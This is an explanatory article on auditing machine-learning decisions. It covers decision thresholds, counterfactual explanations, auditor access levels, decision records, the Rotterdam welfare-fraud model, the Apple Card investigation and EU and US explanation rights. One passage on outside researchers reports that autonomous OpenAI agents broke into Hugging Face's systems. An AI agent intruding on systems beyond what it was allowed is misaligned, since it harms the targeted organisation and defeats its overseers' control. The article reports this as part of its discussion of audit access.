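# Explaining machine-learning decisions for audit: feature attributions, decision boundaries and model weights

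## Models, decisions and audits

Banks, insurers, employers and welfare agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and whose benefit claim gets investigated. These computer programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down, so there is often no written rule to look up when a person is refused. An auditor who wants to know why someone got a particular result, and whether something went wrong, needs an explanation of what the model did. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation. Investigators also need explanations when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, does something harmful.

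### From features to a decision

The inputs to a model are its features: income, say, or the number of missed payments. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, treats a classifier as a function that maps a person's features, x, to a guess about something nobody knows yet, such as whether that person will repay a loan. Usually the function has two steps. It computes a score r(x), which in the ideal case is the probability that someone with those features repays, and then compares the score with a threshold t:

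f(x) = 1 if r(x) > t, and 0 otherwise.

For a lender, 1 means "approve".

The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a bad loan and a wrongly refused customer cost the lender the same, the cheapest policy on average is to approve anyone whose probability of repaying is above 1/2. If a bad loan costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal, approving someone who repays with probability p has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected cost of p, so approval is cheaper only when p is above 0.9. The lender then refuses an applicant who scores 0.85, even if the score is exactly right. An auditor has to examine the score and the threshold separately, since an accurate score can still lead to an unreasonable refusal.

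Rotterdam set its threshold by rank instead. Between 2017 and 2021, officials in the Dutch city used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk and referred the highest-scoring 10 percent for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who obtained the model. With this kind of threshold, whether someone is referred depends partly on everyone else's scores.

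Rotterdam trained its model on the records of people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The learning algorithm fitted the model to the patterns that separate the two groups, and the model's scores are based on those patterns. The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so a high score did not necessarily mean deliberate cheating.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into an output. In the simplest models, each feature has one weight, and the score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Rotterdam's model, which had 315 features, was much harder to read. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person that ended in a number, and the program added up those numbers and scaled the total to between 0 and 1. The cut-offs in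 the questions and the numbers at the ends served as the weights. Neural networks are even harder to read. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, says that humans have no hope of following the exact path from input to output.

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It writes by selecting one fragment after another. An investigator can define a decision boundary for whatever behavior matters, such as whether the model carried out a dangerous request or declined it, although the model has no built-in boundary between "approve" and "refuse".

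### Two rules and one applicant

A toy lender is small enough to work through by hand. It asks whether an applicant has an adequate income (I), a clean payment record (R) and savings (S), and counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0. It might use either of these rules:

- Rule A: approve when 2I + R + S exceeds 2.5.
- Rule B: approve when I + R + S exceeds 2.5.

Rule A requires an adequate income and at least one of a clean payment record and savings. Rule B requires all three. The applicant has an adequate income, a blemished payment record and no savings (I = 1, R = 0, S = 0), so both rules refuse her.

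The decision boundary separates inputs that get one outcome from inputs that get the other. With two features on a continuous scale, such as income and debt, it can be drawn as a line across a chart, with the approvals on one side. Three yes/no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, and the boundary sorts them into two groups. Rule A approves three of the eight and rule B approves one. The rules disagree only about people who have an adequate income and exactly one of the other two features. They agree about everybody else, including this applicant, so her refusal alone does not show which rule the lender uses.

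The lender could give the applicant three kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores how much each feature, such as her missing savings or her payment record, contributed to her result. A decision-boundary explanation identifies either a change that would have led to approval (under rule A, a clean payment record would be enough) or a set of facts about her that guarantee refusal whatever her other answers are. The third kind is the model's weights, which are 2, 1 and 1 in rule A and 1, 1 and 1 in rule B.

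Of the two forms of decision-boundary explanation, the changed version of her application is called a counterfactual explanation, and the set of facts that settles the decision is called a sufficient reason.

### One decision or the whole model

The explanation "The lender refused her because she had neither a clean payment record nor savings" covers one decision and is true under both rules. The statement "The lender wants an adequate income and at least one other good mark" describes a whole model, and it is true only of rule A.

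In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) distinguish between global and local approximations, the simplified models that researchers fit to complex ones. A global approximation covers every possible input, while a local one covers a few cases, typically just one. They compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows the limits can use an approximation without harm, but it can badly mislead a layperson who is given it as "the explanation" and not told where it stops working. They also point out that even a good local explanation is no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

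Using a description of the whole model to explain a single decision is just as risky. Global methods, as *Methods Overview* defines them, describe average behaviour across a dataset, which may not match how the model treated the person who complained. Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports a list of the model's variables with their relative importance. That list cannot show whether being a woman raised a particular woman's score. To find out, the journalists scored everyone in a dataset twice, once as a man and once as a woman, keeping the other features unchanged.

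### Who conducts an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of system-level AI audits, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. It compares this with American aviation, where outside auditors must complete a set training course. By that standard, most of the reviewed work looks more like evaluation than audit. In practice, the word "audit" covers work by several quite different parties.

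Inside a bank, the first to examine a model is usually a validator. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed supervisors' guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that supervisors expect validators to be independent of the people who built the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as assessing the model's design, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it in use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get something changed. A bank's internal audit department checks that the validation is rigorous without redoing it. Validators do not always see everything,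 because a vendor may withhold its code and data. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend to discount an organisation's findings about itself, partly because it rarely publishes them.

Regulators, who work outside the audited company, include bank and insurance supervisors. In the European Union, they can draw on notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to check whether certain high-risk AI systems comply with the law. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which auditors and supervisors require fuller technical information than policyholders do. Similarly, a letter that explains a decision well enough for a loan applicant may not be enough for someone checking the lender.

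Outside researchers, including academics, journalists and specialist firms, mostly have to request access. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years on requests to governments across Europe, and only one of the dozens of cities it contacted, Rotterdam, handed over a model. Other researchers work by invitation, on terms set by the organisation that invites them. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models, OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, list further limits on that investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven pre-agreed questions, they could not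 query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, calls for auditors free of commercial influence and for payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Finally, a lawyer, a union or a public-interest group may investigate on behalf of the affected person, probably from the weakest position of all. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 but can neither verify the figure nor test what would have changed it. Stewart also coded 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions by how much evidence the challengers obtained about the system. Challengers succeeded in one of the 11 resolved cases in which they obtained none, and in 101 of the 109 in which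 they had at least partial access. Stewart did all the coding alone, and cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not measure what access would do for a typical complainant.

### What the auditor can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort auditors' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and compute with the weights and the model's internal activity, and can train the model further to see what behaviour emerges. Grey-box access covers the many degrees between the two. Goyal and colleagues grade access to a language model in steps, from the text of the reply, to the probabilities behind each word, to the network's internal layers. A useful arrangement, which Casper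 and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access, lets auditors run any computation on a model without being able to copy it.

Access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. An auditor who has the model's weights does not automatically have these materials. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data.

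That paper argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough. Auditors can't try every possible input, so their findings depend on which ones they choose, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This criticism doesn't contradict the first paper, which proposes black-box access only as a minimum.

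Auditors can still learn a good deal about a system without seeing its code. Spain's BOSCO program decides who receives a social voucher. It applies fixed rules and involves no training, but it poses the same access problem. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that in 2019 the Spanish organisation revealed errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting aid. Civio did not have the source code, which it had demanded in 2018. Spain's Supreme Court did not order the government to provide it until 2025 (Civio, 2025). Civio now wants to use the code to find out whether there are further errors, which is harder to determine from outside.

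The Rotterdam journalists obtained the model file, the source code and training data without names, which the city had accidentally left in the code of a web page. Yet their central tests, such as scoring each person as a man and then as a woman, used only inputs and outputs. Having the model file let them run as many of these tests as they liked. It also let them check the city's own account of the algorithm. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, states that the algorithm does not process age, but age was among the inputs of the model that Lighthouse Reports examined. The entry may describe a different version. The journalists never got data on how accurate the model was for different groups, so they could test whether women received higher scores than men but could not compare the result with how often investigators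 had found fraud in each group.

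## What an explanation must show when a decision is investigated

How much an explanation must show depends on what someone wants to do with it. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model could find out how being a woman changed someone's score, but a woman who wanted the city to drop its investigation of her would also have needed evidence of an error in her own case.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justification, recourse and contestation as purposes of explanation. To justify using a model at all, the developer and the institution bear the burden of proof and need evidence that it is accurate and fair across everyone it will be used on. Recourse means telling a refused applicant what she could change to get a better decision next time. It assumes the present decision is correct, so she and the institution can cooperate.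 An applicant who contests a decision thinks it was wrong and wants the institution to review or reverse it. She and the institution are then opponents, and she has to find the error.

A one-sentence explanation can sometimes support both recourse and contesting a decision. Suppose the toy lender uses rule A and tells an applicant that it would have approved her if her payment record were clean. She learns what to work on if she has missed payments, or that the lender's file is wrong if she hasn't.

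Huang and Grote also separate two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. They ask only that the affected person get enough information to trigger a review. The auditor who carries out the review must either find the error or rule it out, and needs enough evidence to distinguish one possible cause from another.

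### What went wrong, and where the evidence is

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. A discrimination lawsuit over the rejections alleged that the tests were unrelated to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. According to Huang and Grote, the case depends on the counterfactual that Behm would have got an interview with a better test result. If the model would have rejected him anyway, it is hard to see how he could build a case. If the counterfactual is true, he still has to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the job, and an explanation of the model can't establish either. By contrast, "You would have got an interview if you had been white" may be enough by itself, because the employer has no business using race as a feature.

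Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. Behm might also have got an interview with more work experience, and an employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose will prefer that one. Testing the forbidden features one at a time is not enough either. A model might reject a Black woman if only her race were different, reject her if only her sex were different, and accept her if both were. With k features there are 2^k − 1 combinations to change, so five features require 31 tests, even if each has only one alternative value. Huang and Grote would let people query the model themselves, with a case worker to help them choose the queries, but would limit the number because unlimited queries could let someone copy the model or infer sensitive information from it. An auditor without that limit can test every combination.

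A model can also apply a reasonable pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. The model's 95 percent accuracy doesn't answer his objection, because he is arguing that he is among the 5 percent it gets wrong. An explanation of the model can show that the prediction depended on his diet, but he also needs his medical records and enough medical knowledge to see why the pattern doesn't fit him. An auditor could also check how often the model had been right about other patients with thalassemia, if anyone had recorded their outcomes.

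Errors in data or computation are the hardest to detect from an explanation. Suppose a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her ratio of debt to income is too high. The cause might be a typing mistake, an outdated figure or a wrong formula. A counterfactual would help if it gave the ratio below which the bank would have approved her, since she could calculate that hers was already lower, but she might not be given that one. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants the data it holds on them and ask whether it is right. That would catch the typing mistake and the outdated figure, but to catch the wrong formula, someone would have to recompute the ratio from her income and debts. In all three cases the model correctly processed the number it received, so an explanation could be faithful to the model and still leave the error undiscovered.

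Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that no human is involved in the decision. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often start outside the model, in its purpose, the assumptions behind it or the way an organisation uses it. Someone may have set an unreasonable threshold on an accurate score. Developers may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing, such as a patient's health costs instead of her health needs. A caseworker may have passed on a score without looking at the file. An explanation of the model covers the score at most, so an investigator also needs the documents that record the choice of target and threshold, and a record of what the caseworker did.

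### Five requirements and their tests

An explanation must first be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose measuring consistency, which is how often cases that received the same explanation also got the same outcome. If a lender gave "short credit history" as the reason for 100 decisions, and 60 were refusals and 40 approvals, a short credit history can't by itself have determined the outcomes.

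A lender could pass that test by giving every refused applicant the same invented reason. The auditor therefore also has to find everyone the reason applies to, including people who received a different reason, and check whether they got the same outcome. Dasgupta and colleagues call this sufficiency and count it as part of faithfulness. Suppose the toy lender uses rule A and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. "She has no savings" applies to four kinds, and the lender refuses three of them, so the explanation scores 75 percent. "She has neither a clean payment record nor savings" applies to two kinds, and the lender refuses both, so it scores 100 percent.

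A more specific explanation is more reliable but covers fewer people. Dasgupta and colleagues, for example, explained a model's prediction that a 38-year-old man earned no more than $50,000. A loose explanation applied to 7,438 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for 95 percent of them. A stricter one applied to only 1,690 people, and the model made the same prediction for 98 percent of them. The scores also depend on who is in the data. When the researchers divided the same dataset into two populations, the method that gave the most consistent explanations in one was not the best in the other. A lender that tested its explanations on last year's customers would have to test them again after moving into a new market.

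Counterfactual simulatability concerns what an explanation lets people predict about a model's behaviour on new inputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a language model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too, and can check by asking it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores explanations on generality, which is how far they allow such predictions, and precision, which is how often the predictions are right.

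The test needs a comparison, because people may guess the model's answer correctly without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses two rounds. A predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and guesses the new answer. It then guesses again after seeing the explanation, and any improvement is the explanation's contribution. Nobody can predict the exact wording of long pieces of text, so for these we can only expect the explanation to narrow down what the model might write.

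A true explanation can fail this test. "The lender refused her because she had neither a clean payment record nor savings" is true under both of the toy lender's rules. Savings alone would have been enough under rule A but not under rule B, and a reader can't tell from the explanation which rule the lender used.

An explanation is stable if it survives reasonable changes in how the analyst produced it. The test is to repeat the analysis with other defensible settings, preferably with a different analyst, and see whether the conclusion changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports a companion study in which 73.2 percent of pairs of defensible set-ups led to different conclusions about a single claim about a model's internal workings. Mahale also warns that stable evidence can still be about the wrong thing, so showing that an explanation is stable doesn't show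 that it is faithful.

Finally, someone other than the person who produced the explanation has to be able to check it. Dasgupta and colleagues tried explaining a model's verdicts on film reviews by highlighting every word of each review. No two reviews were the same, so these explanations were perfectly consistent by their definitions, but the estimated consistency was zero because there was never a second case to compare. They proved that when every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one whose consistency is only 50 percent. Even when explanations can repeat, a check needs enough cases. For a model with 2,048 possible explanations, all of them faithful, the estimate took 4,300 cases to reach 0.9.

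The claim also has to be specific enough to be wrong. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026), an outsider can check a claim about an AI agent only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who wrote them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The claim that an agent followed a named policy whenever it emailed an attachment to an external recipient in March can meet this standard, but "our agent is safe" is too vague. Even a well-specified claim becomes undecidable if one of the required records is lost.

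### What records an investigator needs

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a decision, which means running it again on the recorded inputs, from asking a model afterwards why it made the decision. The model's answer is new text and may not match what happened. To replay a decision, or to explain it by any method that runs the model, an investigator needs the materials that went into the decision.

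| What to keep | What the investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input the model received | Tell a wrong record from a faulty model |
| The model version and its settings | Run the model that made the decision and not its successor |
| The threshold in force at the time | Tell whether the score or the cut-off caused the refusal |
| The source and date of each piece of data | Trace a wrong value back to where it entered |
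| Later processing steps | Explain why the outcome differs from the model's output |
| Human interventions | Find out whether someone changed the result or just passed it on |

A language model's input includes the full prompt and any documents the system retrieved. Its word choice is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different text the next time. Under Mahale's specification for records of multi-step AI systems, the record should also include the random draws.

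Organisations rarely have all this in one place. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, found more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. Some record what the model did, and others record which business rule applied or how data moved between systems, but none covers the whole decision. Cobbe and colleagues add that the record has to capture what people and systems actually did, because practice drifts from the written procedure. If a manual says that a caseworker reviews every refusal, an investigator who relies on it may report a review that never happened.

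An investigator may be able to replay a decision and still not know whether it was a good one. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a log can be sufficient to reproduce an output without containing enough information to judge whether the model was fit for the purpose or whether the right data was available. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also calls for a history of changes, so that an investigator can establish what state the system was in when the harm occurred and what had changed beforehand.

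Records can also be empty or false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) says a record should let a reader explain a decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes tested a standard automated format check, which accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route for challenge were all blank. Stricter checks catch blanks, but none of them detects false content. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records or falsifying them. Timing matters because a reader can't distinguish an honest explanation written months later from an excuse. Brandes also examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, and 18 contained no written explanation of why the item fell under the rule.

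### Decisions that pass through several firms

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from a vendor, and the vendor uses another company's language model to sort each applicant's transactions into categories. The bank rejects an applicant in May, the company replaces the model in June, and the applicant complains in September. The bank has her score, and the vendor may have the sorted transactions, but nobody can rerun the model that sorted them. If that model misclassified her rent as gambling, the error may be impossible to reproduce.

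Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, say that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the processing that followed. The organisation that has to explain the decision therefore often lacks the evidence. *Decision Provenance* (2018) had already proposed tracing data and decisions through the whole chain of systems, which requires every firm in the chain to keep its part of the record and hand it over.

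Firms may not know what to ask for. Each company that builds on a language model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. According to *Position is Power* (2025), these instructions can alter the model's behaviour significantly, and the other companies in the chain are often unaware of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may come from how several firms' components interact and appear only when the combined system is in use. Testing each component separately would miss such a risk.

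Retention periods can also leave gaps in the evidence. Mahale notes that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years but logs for as little as six months, and that no single company has to hold the complete trace. An investigator could have a good description of how the system generally worked but no record of what it did on the day in question.

Even with a complete trace, an investigator has to choose what "caused" means. Mahale simulated a four-step chain in which one step retrieved a value and a later step usually acted on it. One rule for finding the cause selects the step where the outcome became inevitable, which was always the later step. Another selects the step whose own action made the most difference, which was usually the retrieval. The two rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs. Both are reasonable, so an investigator who blames one supplier's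 component has to specify which definition of cause they used.

### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, Apple Card, in August 2019, and Goldman made the credit decisions. In November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. His wife wrote in *About the Apple Card* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2019) that she had never paid late, had no debts and had a higher credit score than he did. Apple Card's representatives had told her "It's just the algorithm," and gave her no explanation and no way to make her case.

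The couple's evidence was enough to trigger a review, especially after one of Apple's co-founders reported the same thing about his own wife, but not enough to show discrimination. Two people can share bank accounts and still have quite different credit histories, and neither couple could see what information the bank had used.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes two inquiries. One examined whether the bank treated women worse as a group. The Department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints. It analysed the data with regression, a statistical method that can compare outcomes for men and women while holding other characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no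 evidence of unlawful discrimination.

Scoring each applicant once as a man and once as a woman, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model, would have been of little use here. The Department found that the bank had a programme for keeping sex and other prohibited characteristics out of its model, and changing a feature that a model doesn't use doesn't affect its scores. A model can still disadvantage women through features that tend to differ between the sexes, so the Department had to compare actual outcomes.

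Because a result about 400,000 people doesn't explain any one credit limit, the Department asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. The bank identified factors such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, and the Department found the decisions consistent with the bank's credit policy. Spouses who thought their finances were identical typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

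The bank had been able to explain its decisions all along, but customers had no way to get the explanations for their own cases. The law required the bank to explain refusals, but not the size of a credit limit, and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. After the publicity, the bank reviewed the two women's files, raised their limits to match their husbands' within days and abolished the waiting period. Heinemeier Hansson got her decision changed without getting a real explanation, and nothing in the Department's findings suggests that the original limit was a mistake.

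The published findings would be hard for an outsider to check because the report gives neither the regression's numerical results nor the list of characteristics it held constant. The list matters because income and credit history can reflect past discrimination, as the Department acknowledges, and holding them constant means treating any gap they produce as legitimate.

It helped that one company had made all the decisions and held the data. By contrast, customers' disputes over card transactions had to pass from Apple to Goldman, and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later found that Apple had failed to forward tens of thousands of them, according to FX News Group's *CFPB orders Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay over $89M*.

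The credit decisions depended on one outside source, the credit reports Goldman obtained from the agency TransUnion. The Department cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission that 5 percent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. The Department's regression could not distinguish a woman with such an error from a woman who really had a worse credit record.

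## What laws and supervisors require to be explained

What an organisation must explain depends on the country, the type of decision and who is asking. An applicant can usually get a short explanation of her own case, while a regulator can ask for data, documents and sometimes source code.

### The €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people who are subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. CK relied on the GDPR to ask the firm how it had reached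 that result.

The firm had told CK a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had explained too little. The firm supplied nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. This time Vienna's administrative court had to specify what the firm must disclose, so it appointed an expert.

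The expert wanted CK to have the personal data the firm had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value, so that she could recalculate her own score. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose other people's scores from the same period, produced by the same rule, so that she could check whether it had told her the truth. Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an advisory opinion given to the CJEU before its judgment, puts the number at 25 or more comparable cases, with the people identifiable.

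The CJEU set a different standard, under which CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet it. The court reasoned that the right exists to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it. The firm must find a simple way to explain its system, however complex the system is.

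The court objected to giving someone a formula in place of an explanation. The toy lender's rule A, "approve when 2I + R + S exceeds 2.5", is also a formula, but most applicants could use it with a sentence or two of help. The judgment does not stop a firm from adding its formula to a plain explanation for someone who wants to check the arithmetic.

The court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on the case, endorses it as a good method. The suggestion doesn't replace the requirement that CK can understand which of her data the firm used. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might go into a factor. If the firm told CK only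 that a different address would have got her the contract, she still wouldn't know whether it had also used her sex.

A different part of Article 15 entitles CK to see her personal data, so she can check it for errors. Checking the explanation is harder. The Vienna court had worried that a firm could get away with supplying false information if nobody could verify it. The CJEU requires the firm to describe what it actually did and to explain why its real profile of CK differed from the favourable result it had sent her. A false explanation would break the law, but CK might never find out, because the ruling doesn't give her a right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted her to have.

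### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal one. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data, such as the comparison cases.

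An authority may therefore get to examine the formula while CK receives a summary. Richard de la Tour recounts that the Vienna court had already recognized that the person loses detail she might need to check the explanation or challenge the decision. She has to rely on the authority to check it for her and to have someone with the expertise to do so.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services firms. It warned that a general description of a scoring method will probably not be enough and that the explanation must cover the individual's own case. It also said that it would apply the judgment immediately and that firms that failed to comply could face fines. Some courts had previously accepted less. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites an Amsterdam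 appeal court that required only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and an Austrian court that took a similar view. As an explanation of one refusal, a list of general weights has the same weakness as the list of important variables that Rotterdam gave the journalists.

The GDPR right is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every refusal, or by buying its scores from another company. The CJEU addressed bought scores in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise the agency could have argued that it made no decision, while the lender argued that it had no algorithm to explain.

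### New European rights for borrowers and others

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives loan applicants rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. Applicants can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the result. Because this is a directive, applicants exercise these rights under their own country's law.

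The directive doesn't define "logic". Górski lists what a lender might offer to explain it: the fact that it used an AI system, the data that went in, the general effect of each feature, each feature's effect on the decision about this applicant, or the full mathematics. The GDPR uses similar words, so Górski treats it as an important guide to what the directive means. On that approach, the CJEU's judgment would prevent a lender from offering only the full mathematics, and disclosing only that it used AI would fall far short of describing the procedure it applied.

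Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a broader right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. A person can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. In a benefits case, the explanation should reveal whether a caseworker examined the file or just passed on the score.

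Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive covers that. Job applicants and benefit claimants are more likely to need Article 86, especially when a human made the final decision and the GDPR right doesn't apply.

It is less clear when people can start using the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems listed in Annex III, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also records. The postponement covers three sections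 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it already applies.

An organisation could argue otherwise, since the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Until it takes effect, there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. The amended Act also exempts organisations whose systems were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly. Those whose systems are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If a city scored a benefit claimant in 2027 with a model like Rotterdam's, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone. She could also invoke the GDPR, but she would have to show that the score largely determined the decision.

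### The main reasons for an American refusal

In the United States, section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a refused applicant its reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

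The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Insufficient savings" could therefore be an adequate reason even though it doesn't tell her how much she would have needed, which an explanation of the kind the CJEU suggested would have to include.

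The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a credit-scoring system to pick the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing minimum, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

The two methods can give different principal reasons for the same refusal. Suppose the toy lender uses rule A and refuses the applicant who has an adequate income, a blemished payment record and no savings. Among people who only just pass, 75 percent have a clean record and 25 percent have savings. She falls 0.75 points short of their average on payment record and 0.25 points short on savings, so the principal reason is her payment record. Suppose also that many of the lender's other applicants have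 savings but little income, so that 30 percent of all applicants have a clean record and 60 percent have savings. Compared with the average for all applicants, she falls 0.3 points short on payment record and 0.6 points short on savings, so the principal reason is her lack of savings.

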